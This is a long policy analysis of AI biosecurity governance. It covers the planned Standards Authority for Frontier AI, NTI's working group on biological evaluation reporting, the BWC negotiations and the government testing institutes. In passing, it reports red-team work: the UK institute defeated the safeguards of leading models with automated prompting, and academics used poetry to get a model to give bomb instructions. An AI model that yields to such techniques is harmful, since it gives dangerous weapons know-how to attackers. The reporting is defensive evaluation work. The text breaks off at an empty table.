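On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

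The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. Meta belongs to the FMF, so members of the existing industry body disagree about whether they want a stronger one.

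The new authority would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and work out how companies should meet their existing voluntary commitments. This work could affect biosecurity, since developers already test for dangerous biological capabilities. In late September the planners had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some of the planners doubted that it had the resources to do it all.

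The founders had not announced any enforcement powers either. A broker that defies FINRA can lose the right to do business, but an AI company could presumably leave a voluntary authority. The founders might pressure one another, and customers or insurers might come to expect certification. But without a law behind it, the authority would depend on its members' consent, much as the FMF does.

Competitors are more worried that it would have too much power. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He supports guardrails, but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them. Both Cohere and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in this argument. The Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that American antitrust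 regulators have also signalled scepticism about giving AI companies an exemption to coordinate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need one.

A person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The FMF's record gives this view some support. It has produced useful papers and funded useful research, but after three years its founders evidently thought they needed another body to set standards.

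The authority would write its own criteria for which models to cover. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though they could come under the rules later if their models became capable enough. Their exclusion would leave a serious gap in biosecurity, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

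## How shared standards for biological evaluations are written

Anyone who judges AI models by their biological capabilities, including the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, needs comparable test results. Two organisations can now test the same model and publish scores that seem to contradict each other, and readers often can't tell whether the test or the settings caused the difference. In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice to address this. NTI wants the group, which is part of the AIxBio Global Forum, to produce shared terms and a minimum baseline for reporting results. SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, provides technical input.

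### Who may join and what they may discuss

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the rules for joining the group. Participants work for organisations that develop or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They join by invitation, after a short call in which NTI judges whether their work fits. Frontier developers run such evaluations, so their staff would qualify. But NTI does not publish the membership list, so outsiders cannot tell which companies, if any, have joined.

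Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Everything they present or discuss must already be lawfully public, and any analysis of methods must stay high-level and non-operational. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished technical details or laboratory protocols. They also may not share confidential material, even with the names removed.

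The Chatham House Rule therefore lets participants give opinions without being identified, but it does not keep what they say secret. For example, an employee of one developer could say that a rival's published test is badly designed, and nobody could attribute the remark to that developer afterwards.

The group has no authority over anyone and will not run or certify evaluations of particular models, audit or endorse a company's safety framework, or make decisions about releases. These limits probably make it easier for a company to take part, because the group cannot give its models a failing result.

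### What the group plans to do

The first of the group's four lines of work is comparing results. NTI treats a score as a description of how a particular system performed under a particular procedure. The system includes the model, its settings, its safeguards and any tools or extra software. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring, the baseline and how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to perform well (elicitation). The group will work out which of these must be the same for a fair comparison and which only need to be reported. Even good reporting cannot show that two different tests measure the same ability.

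The second line connects test results to published accounts of how someone might cause harm. The third examines whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, produce repeatable scores, and can still distinguish between strong models. This last problem is already serious. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. The tasks that still do are mostly difficult, and recent models have made much of their progress on them.

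Fourth, the group will specify what further evidence a company or government needs before it uses a test result to change a safeguard, restrict access or release a model.

NTI expects four initial products from all this:

- a research agenda, which may also suggest who is well placed to do the work;
- a taxonomy that classifies evaluations by their purpose and by what they test;
- a reporting template with common fields, including assumptions, uncertainty and the decision that the result should inform;
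- an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release, then examine why their answers differ.

### What each kind of study can show

The taxonomy will separate what researchers test from what they can conclude from the results. Capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies can look alike, and a single project may include all three, but researchers use them to answer different questions.

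| Kind of study | What researchers test | What a sound result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A model, alone or with tools | How well it performs specified tasks | Whether a person could use that ability to cause harm |
| Safeguard evaluation | Refusals, filters and other controls | Whether the controls work in the tested setup | Whether the model has a dangerous ability underneath |
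| Uplift study | People with and without AI | How much access changes their performance | Whether other people, tasks or models would give the same result |

A high score in a capability evaluation is easier to interpret than a low one. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators used a poor prompt or gave it the wrong tools. The second explanation is a particular worry with agents. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on computer-based biology tasks of a kind that once required experienced biologists, and their scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns policymakers that evaluators often don't state such design choices, even though they change what a result implies about risk.

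Safeguard evaluations have the opposite weakness, in that they don't measure the model's underlying knowledge. If a model refuses every dangerous question, evaluators learn only that its refusals worked against those questions in that setup. Someone who removes or bypasses the safeguards may get very different answers.

Uplift studies come closest to answering the question most people care about, but they are expensive and often too small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which some people carried out a complex procedure with ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others with the internet alone. The pilot had too few participants for a statistically significant result. The team suggested that future studies concentrate on how AI helps, by watching people use it.

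Larger studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology and other fields. The median study had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between people with and without AI, would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI raised the success rate from 10% to roughly a third. It would probably miss an increase from 10% to 20%. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, want a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims (0.005 instead of the usual 0.05), which would require even larger trials.

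None of these studies measures biological risk directly. NTI says that to infer a change in risk, an analyst needs a threat model specifying who might attack, in what setting and by what route. The analyst also needs evidence that the AI ability removes an obstacle on that route or makes the resulting harm worse.

The effect of an AI model on risk depends on which obstacle it reduces. In a hypothetical project with three steps, a person has a 50% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing each of the others, so the chance of completing all three is 0.5%. A model that raises the chance of completing the first step to 90% would raise the overall chance to 0.9%. A model that instead raises the chance of completing the second step to 50% would raise the overall chance to 2.5%, although both models improved one step by 40 percentage points. A benchmark on the first step could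 therefore show large gains while the danger grew only modestly. The risk also depends on how many people try, which no test of a model can measure.

### One model, two scores

A second invented example shows what the reporting template could and could not settle. Two evaluators give the same model the same 100 biology questions and compare its score with an expert baseline of 65%. The first sets the model's reasoning effort to "high", which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. The model scores 62%, and the evaluator reports that it falls short of experts. The second uses the "max" setting, the model scores 71%, and the evaluator reports that it beats experts.

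The model scored below the baseline at one setting and above it at the other. If neither report mentions the setting, they contradict each other. Adding a field for the setting removes the contradiction. NTI uses the same pair of settings to show how a score can change without a new model, and notes that evaluators do not always report them.

NAAIMES is a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort alongside their results and choose a setting that suits the purpose of the test.

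The next field is uncertainty, because a hundred questions are only a sample of those the evaluators could have asked. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The same calculation gives 52% to 71% for the first evaluator's result and 61% to 79% for the second's. Both ranges include the experts' 65%, so neither evaluator had good grounds for placing the model above or below the experts.

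The second evaluator would need roughly 250 questions to distinguish 71% from the 65% baseline. The first would need about 1,000 because 62% is closer to the baseline. Running the same 100 questions ten times would not solve this, because repeated runs reduce the noise in the model's answers but not the chance variation in which questions were chosen. The evaluators can still learn whether the higher setting helped by comparing the two sets of answers question by question.

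If the baseline itself came from 12 experts whose scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the true average for such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 73%. The meaning of a baseline also depends on which experts took the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes two SecureBio tests with different kinds of baseline. In one, a score of 33% exceeds the median of expert biologists who answered questions matched to their own specialities, while in the other, 14% exceeds the average of biologists with PhDs. A model that passes both marks has therefore "beaten experts" in two different senses. Where readers would expect a human comparison, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a rigorous one as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a claim about capability.

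Refusals can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose the first evaluator left the safeguards on, and the model refused eight of the 100 questions and answered 62 correctly. It scores 62% if refusals count as wrong, which is below the baseline, but 67% if they are excluded, which is above it. However, the refused questions may have been the hardest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that scores without refusals may cover different questions for different models, and advises readers to consider them together with the raw score and the refusal rate.

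With all these fields filled in, the evaluators would agree about what happened. They might still disagree about what to do.

The first could argue that most customers never use the maximum setting. This is a weak argument about deliberate misuse if the public can select that setting, because an attacker would presumably choose whatever works best. The argument is much stronger if the developer reserves the setting for vetted users. The dispute is therefore about the threat model and the conditions of release.

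The second disagreement is about how cautious to be. One company might add safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out that a model matches experts, as Anthropic did on a related question with Claude Opus 4. Another might wait for clear evidence that the model matches them. Given a range of 61% to 79%, both companies could read the result correctly, yet the first would act and the second would not.

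The group's planned exercise should be useful because it will separate differences in interpreting the evidence from differences in threat models and decision rules. It will not choose between the decision rules. Participants from AI institutes, model developers and the biosecurity field discussed that choice at a side event NTI and RAND held during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and NTI reports that they stressed the need for experts to agree on red lines for biological risk. The working group's published plans do not include setting red lines.

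### Where the shared terms come from

NTI says that its taxonomy will build on existing work, and it links to documents with rather different purposes from industry, RAND and government institutes.

The Frontier Model Forum published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in December 2024, after consulting experts inside and outside its member firms. The taxonomy classifies evaluations by method and domain. The methods are benchmarks, which give a model fixed questions or tasks; red-team exercises, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully; and controlled studies of human performance. The domains range from general scientific knowledge and reasoning to hazardous knowledge and the automation of biological work. Readers can use the taxonomy to identify what kind of test a company ran, but it offers little help in judging whether the company ran the test well.

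RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers how to make benchmarks and uplift studies of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models rigorous, with advice for each stage from design to documentation. Its intended readers include companies that must evaluate their models under the EU AI Act.

The government institutes' guidance is narrower and more procedural. NAAIMES recommends, for example, that evaluators adjust their prompts on one part of a test, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and calculate the final score from the rest. Its guidance draws heavily on draft American guidance that was open for public comment until March 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The NAAIMES guidance leaves out safeguard tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which are a large part of the working group's programme. The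 network also does not include China. NTI's group therefore has a gap to fill, even if its technical advice on benchmarks turns out much the same.

Some industry terms have clearly passed into the shared documents. NTI lists "benchmark evaluations" and "red-team exercises" as designs for capability studies, and both are headings in the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy, to which NTI links. The Forum in turn borrowed from OpenAI, one of its members. It divides the creation of a biological threat into six stages and cites an OpenAI report with five similar stages, along with two sources from outside the industry.

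The definition of an uplift study has spread further. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that such studies typically use randomised trials to "form a grounded assessment of" a model's impact on what people can do. A 2025 definition by Patricia Paskov of RAND and colleagues uses the same five words in a nearly identical sentence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, quotes Paskov's version. NAAIMES refers evaluators to RAND for guidance on uplift studies. The dates suggest the wording began in an industry document, though an outside expert the FMF consulted could have supplied it.

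Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. Kelly and colleagues found that RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, while the UK AI Security Institute associates it with harmful tasks by bad actors. Anthropic uses it similarly to the institute but does not define the method. OpenAI rarely uses it, and has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

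NTI uses some of its own terms and categories rather than the industry's. It uses "biological capability evaluations" for what the Frontier Model Forum calls "bio safety evaluations", and "biological AI models" for what the Forum still called "biological tools" in its July 2026 brief. NTI also gives safeguard tests their own category, while the Forum treats them partly as a type of benchmark and partly as a version of its other categories. The separate category makes it harder to present a model's refusals as evidence that it lacks an ability.

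NTI's threat models, which specify an actor, a deployment environment and a pathway to harm, may also have a Chinese influence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that analyses risk through the environment, the source of the threat and the model's capability. Concordia co-convenes the working group, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence, but most threat models contain similar elements.

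This influence is fairly mild. Companies ran many of the early tests, and nine of the 18 public evaluations in the appendix to the Forum's taxonomy came from its members, so it is unsurprising that their terms spread. The companies' choice of terms matters less than the content they publish.

### What the public-information rule leaves out

The group has good reasons to share only public information. As in the wider Forum, unpublished details could help an attacker or give away trade secrets. NTI lists "technical data or technology", a phrase from American export control law, among the things the group will not exchange. Because evaluators from China and the United States attend the same meetings, a looser rule would probably have kept the American companies away.

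The companies decide what evidence the group can use, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises them to withhold much of what the group needs. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) puts the models tested, the general method, the main findings, human baselines and limitations in the public tier. It limits in-depth methods, fully specified threat models and detailed interpretation to trusted networks, along with details of how evaluators enhanced a model's performance, for example by adding software or training it further. For uplift studies, it recommends keeping the detailed methods within those networks or entirely private.

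A company that followed this advice could publish enough to show the group that two results differ, but not enough to explain why. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted details of model enhancements made public, but it left them out of the public tier because there was no consensus.

The advice could also distort the public record. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the model's overall level of risk. It also reports that some experts want greater openness when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Each position is sensible on its own, but together they mean that the public, and therefore the working group, would know most about the tests of the least worrying models.

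Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were not expected to be made public because of security or commercial concerns. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. Paskov and colleagues attribute the low participation to limits on what companies can disclose, not to a lack of interest.

Changing the template could reduce the problem, and would be better than sharing secrets in the meetings. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer show sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its public report. The working group could add a field for this statement without handling the details itself. Readers would then know that someone competent had checked the test, although the statement would not help the group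 compare companies' methods.

Another useful field would record who paid for the evaluation and how the evaluator is connected to the developer. ISED recommends disclosing potential conflicts of interest, but neither the fields NTI has announced for its template nor the FMF's public tier includes this. Disclosing this information would reveal nothing hazardous, and it matters because developers often test their own models.

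The template will be voluntary, so companies may leave fields blank, but the blanks would still be informative. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) has already compared three developers' reports with STREAM to see what each included and omitted. If Chinese, European and American evaluators all helped write the template, the same check would be possible across many more companies, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss the missing items as one research group's preferences.

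## How the companies' role compares with that of governments and academics

NTI's working group and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can only persuade, so both depend on AI developers agreeing to take part. The companies have much less influence at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), where only states make decisions, any state can block one, and a company's opinion matters only if a government adopts it. But the BWC's members have spent four years negotiating a single report, while AI developers have released several generations of models.

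### Four years of negotiation in Geneva

The members of the BWC hold a review conference about every five years. The ninth, in 2022, created a Working Group, open to all member states, to find ways to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven subjects include verification, scientific developments and cooperation on peaceful biology. The conference gave the group 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and asked it to report to the next review conference, in 2027.

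The Working Group decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any delegation objects. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, often describes consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. The rule protects small states from large ones, but it also lets one delegation hold up all the others, and several sessions have ended with little progress.

The 2022 conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024, delegates did not try to adopt a procedural report after a disruption on the penultimate evening, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025). The December 2025 session closed without a final report. *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), by Richard Guthrie, who writes the project's daily accounts of the meetings, records only modest progress in February 2026.

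By August the delegates were working through a colour-coded draft. Green marked text agreed in formal meetings, yellow marked text agreed informally, and the rest had no colour. According to Guthrie's reports on that session, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations objected on the first day to turning some yellow passages green, and Meyer asked why they had accepted the same words in the informal talks. He ended the day early and told everyone to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

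Small groups then made better progress in private, and by the end of the session 93.5% of the text was green or yellow. The report was further from completion than this figure suggests, because agreement on each passage is provisional until states accept the whole report, and the remaining passages include some very old disputes. For example, some countries that import biological technology want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporters want to keep that decision for themselves.

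Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States was also alone in its position on some points in August, including the wording on regional balance in a new committee of scientists. None of the main disputes he describes concerned AI developers' duties, so it would be hard to blame the companies for the delay.

The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 conference could act without delay. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Meyer told delegates that the report may need to let the 2027 conference put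 its decisions into practice immediately, because those decisions could otherwise be delayed until the following conference, in 2032.

### How a company gets into the room

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) has headings for participants such as member states, observer states, agencies, non-governmental organisations and research institutes, but none for companies. It also leaves space to list organisations that gave technical briefings during the formal meetings, but only intergovernmental ones. Company employees can more easily speak at a side event, which a state, a UN body or a non-profit hosts outside negotiating hours.

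For a long time, AI developers seem to have made little use of side events. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) programme for December 2024 lists 20 of them. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, spoke at two, but none of the named speakers worked for an AI developer, although two events dealt at least partly with AI. No developer spoke when NTI presented the AIxBio Global Forum's statement in August 2025 either, though NTI invited Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation.

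In February 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held an online briefing for member states, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). The listed speakers were Tse, who is from a non-profit, Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge, and an official from the EU's AI Office. None of them was from a company that builds frontier AI.

This changed on 20 August 2026, when the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit, hosted a side event with Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic and Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to UNODA's programme, they were to tell states what current AI systems can and cannot do that is relevant to biological risk, how quickly this is changing and what the limits of the evidence are. No speaker from Google DeepMind was listed.

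The 45-minute event took place before the day's negotiations began and clashed with another side event. Some delegations had only one person available for most of the session. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University was the only listed speaker from outside an AI developer, and few diplomats could have checked what the companies said about their own products. UNODA posted the speakers' presentations for another event that day but not for this one, so outsiders cannot check the companies' account either.

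Taylor works on Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological and similar weapons. He is also on the programme of the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt*, an American event on AI and biological threats to which OpenAI is sending a different employee. Discussions like these let a company explain itself to people who may later write rules, but it has no vote in either place.

Companies could also gain a role by donating money. The October 2025 draft would create a voluntary fund, mainly for cooperation on peaceful uses of biology, to which companies could contribute. Any company that gave at least 20% of the fund's target budget should be invited to observe its steering group, speak there and submit documents. States and international agencies would need to give only 10%. The steering group would select aid projects rather than write rules for AI, so a donor's influence over anything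 that affects AI developers would be indirect. In August the delegates still disagreed about whether to accept money from anyone other than member states. Only the United States opposed accepting such money in the open meeting.

States also discuss using AI to enforce the treaty. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, gave the keynote at *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), a side event on how AI might help with verification. The event concerned a proposal from the US president, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project noted that many parts of it were still unresolved. If states pursue the idea, AI companies could become suppliers to the BWC as well as a source of the risks it has to consider, and would gain a commercial interest in how verification works.

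### A scientific committee for the treaty

The BWC has no permanent body to assess new science. The 2022 conference asked the Working Group to design one, and the October 2025 draft proposes two standing groups that would work in sequence.

- The Review Group would be open to all member states, each of which could nominate one expert. It would meet for about four days a year and write a broad review of the year's topics.
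- The Reporting Committee would have 25 members, whom the review conference would appoint from states' nominees. It would use the review to write findings and recommendations, over two meetings of three days each.

Both groups would work by consensus but record minority views, and neither could make policy. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could also study narrow questions in depth.

The committee resembles the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. That board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Their terms rotate, and the board has an informal balance of regions and sexes. UNIDIR (2026) reports that speakers at an August event on the BWC's plans thought these features had helped the board stay independent and legitimate.

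The BWC's proposal differs mainly in adding the Review Group. This gives every member a part in the process, which matters because any state can block the result. It also means that experts from potentially more than 180 countries would have to agree on a review before the committee could finish its work. The BWC has far fewer staff to support its scientists than the OPCW, which is a full international organisation. Its support unit has four full-time posts, which the draft would raise to seven.

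Under the draft, committee members should come from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies", and defence and military organisations. Google DeepMind might count as a biological company because of its work on proteins, but OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description less well. Employees of AI developers could more easily join a temporary working group, which can include experts from outside the standing groups and whose chair can invite others from industry. But states would approve each group by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline, so one government could stop a group on AI from forming.

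Members would have to declare any conflict of interest to the chair, who would inform the other members and could ask the person to step aside. In August delegates asked what would happen to an expert who concealed a conflict, but they did not settle the question. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, thinks experts take declarations seriously because their reputations and future funding are at risk. This is probably true of academics, but it may be less true of company employees, whose careers depend more on their employers. The meetings would also be closed, so journalists and other scientists could not easily spot conflicts the chair had missed.

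The scientists could not choose their broad themes either. The review conference would choose these by consensus, although the scientists could suggest specific topics. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, wants states to make AI and the life sciences the first theme straight away. In UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations*, she points out that AI models change in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. She also wants the BWC's language on voluntary codes of conduct to mention people who work in AI, many of whom have no training in biosecurity. This small change would at least make clear to governments that their duty to promote responsible science extends to AI companies.

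### The trial in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, has already tried this two-part design with the US National Academies. An online meeting in November 2023 served as the open group, and 38 technical experts from 32 countries then met in Trieste, Italy, in late February 2024 as the smaller one. At least 26 of those countries had only one expert there, so no country could dominate by numbers.

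The organisers chose AI because it was topical. The experts discussed how it might affect biosecurity and international cooperation under the BWC, and the InterAcademy Partnership published the result as a report from an imaginary science adviser to the treaty. The experts stressed that the BWC needs continuous review of AI trends, not an occasional study. A second report covered procedure, including how to pick topics, find diverse experts and keep the process transparent. It concluded that the mechanism was feasible and valuable.

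The organisers were judging their own exercise, so their favourable verdict is not surprising. Still, they did show that a group of this size could discuss a difficult technical subject and produce a report. The trial could not show whether governments would agree on the members or accept advice they disliked, because it did not bind them. Almost three years later, states were still negotiating the real version. Much of what the experts knew about AI models in early 2024 is now out of date, which supports their request for continuous review.

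### Government testing institutes

Diplomats in Geneva cannot examine an AI model, but since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, in most cases because the developers agree to provide access. The UK AI Security Institute is one of the largest. It has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published by The Star.

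Part of the institute's work is evaluating safeguards. A team asks a model for dangerous information. If the model refuses, the testers try other approaches, including software that sends it thousands of prompts. They tell the company what got through, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and says it has got AI systems to give instructions for making biological weapons.

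Most companies do the same tests themselves, but the institute can compare several companies' models and does not lose sales if the results are bad. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies, which know things about possible attackers that a company does not.

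The institute can also work quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it access to Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Those tests concerned cyber security. Biological experiments would usually take much longer, but computer-based biology tests could in principle be about as fast.

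The British institute has no regulatory power, so it can tell a developer that a model's safeguards fail but cannot stop the release. It does not receive details of how the companies train their models, and it shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is often sensible in biology, but it means the public has to trust the institute much as it has to trust the developers.

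The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, on a much smaller budget. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. The British figure probably covers several years, but the gap is large even so. This helps explain why the planners of the companies' new standards authority have doubts about the American centre's resources. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, yet its testing body is the less well funded of the two.

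Testing institutes have begun to cooperate with one another, and in 2026 the NAAIMES network issued their joint guidance on automated tests. In February 2025, NTI and RAND brought staff from several institutes together with AI developers in Paris. The institutes saw value in a shared research agenda on technical guardrails and thought outside experts could help them with it. According to NTI, participants also discussed expanding the institutes' international network and having institutes take part in the AIxBio Global Forum. The Forum has more than 25 members, but none of the members it has publicly named works for a testing institute.

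Smaller countries could share the cost of specialists and tests by cooperating, but cooperation cannot give them access to a model. According to the New York Times, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but none was given access.

### What academics contribute

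Academics can take on long or unfashionable questions that companies and governments have little reason to study. For example, researchers at King's College London and the non-profit VERTIC borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards to study how outsiders might detect a biological weapons programme. They mapped hypothetical routes to a weapon, listed the signs each step might leave and asked which monitoring measures would detect them. UNIDIR reports that the exercise revealed practical gaps in the information BWC members now share with one another.

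Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are studying how inspectors might monitor industrial production without learning a manufacturer's secrets. Their AI system looks for signs that someone has replaced the expected strain of bacteria with another. The work is at an early stage, but it shows that some of AI's most relevant uses for the treaty may not require a frontier developer.

Academics and research organisations also help decide which abilities deserve the most attention. The research organisation RAND grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk so that governments can spot the most dangerous ones early without restricting the rest. A list from outside the industry is useful because each developer otherwise sets its own thresholds. Outsiders can use the list to ask a company why it does not test for a particular ability.

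Independent review is perhaps the most valuable contribution researchers make. They can compare what companies publish with an outside standard, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti did with three developers' model reports. They can also test the safeguards of any public model without an invitation from the company. The New York Times mentions Italian academics who recently used poetry to get a model to give bomb-related instructions.

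Academics have a much harder time than developers measuring what a model can do without its safeguards, because normally only the developer can provide that version. Academic work is also slow, since careful research with human participants takes months, as the two uplift studies of February 2026 did. By the time others read the results, the companies have usually replaced the models.

Funding is another constraint, because some of the best-known outside research, including the Virology Capabilities Test, has relied partly on money from the industry. A researcher who hopes for another grant or early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers, even if the developers ask for nothing in return.

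Academics who are independent of the companies can still favour their own country. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the safeguards on frontier models mostly voluntary and criticises American policy as fragmented and slow, but it also says the United States must preserve its lead in AI and biotechnology. That position is common in Washington, but a scientist in Beijing or Nairobi would probably start from a different one.

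### China and countries without frontier developers

China takes part through companies, government and academics, and the lines between them are blurred. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose employee spoke beside OpenAI and Anthropic in Geneva, develops its own models but is state-backed. Chinese developers are absent from the FMF and from the AIxBio Global Forum's public lists, so despite its limits, the Geneva side event brought together on one panel developers who do not usually appear together in biosecurity forums.

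Chinese academics are more established in this field. Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University joined a BWC side event on DNA screening in 2024 and another in August 2026 on mirror biology, the study of molecules and possible organisms that are mirror images of natural ones. His university's centre for biosafety research was one of 15 organisations that endorsed INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came out of a dialogue among Americans, Chinese and others that two non-profits host. None of the 15 was a frontier developer. Four were from mainland China, and others came from countries including India, Poland and Guinea.

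Under the recommendations, governments would involve AI and biotechnology companies in discussions of future rules, including any regulations, but the companies would not have the final say. Governments would also build or oversee their own capacity to test models for dangerous biological abilities, and consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. Organisations in the United States and China agreed on this much even though their governments compete over AI.

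Governments find such agreement harder. They have disagreed over how to refer to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists, though its content does not seem to have been the problem. Chinese and American academics helped develop the code, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed it. Under the October 2025 draft, BWC members would have welcomed the guidelines as one useful model, but by August 2026 the wording was only "acknowledge". The United States wanted to delete the sentence and Iran wanted only to take note of the guidelines. China replied that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

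Most BWC members have no frontier developer. The treaty serves them much better than the companies' forums do, because they attend by right and can block a decision just as the United States or China can. They cannot always use these rights well. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session, but when the talks split into parallel groups, some small delegations said privately that they could not follow them all. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) suggests that non-governmental organisations can help by explaining the science to such delegations. This is useful, but it also gives those organisations some influence over what the delegates hear.

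These countries also worry about being shut out of the benefits. Nelson proposes that the BWC count cloud computing and secure access to AI models as assistance, alongside laboratory equipment. She thinks this would spread modern biology with less risk than shipping hardware or publishing sensitive models. Her proposal would also bring customers to the few companies that sell such services and leave the recipients dependent on them. Geoffrey Otim, another of UNIDIR's panellists, proposes combining safeguards for AI design tools with training and support, so that countries in the Global South can both use the tools and help control them.

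### The three groups compared

| | AI developers | Governments | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
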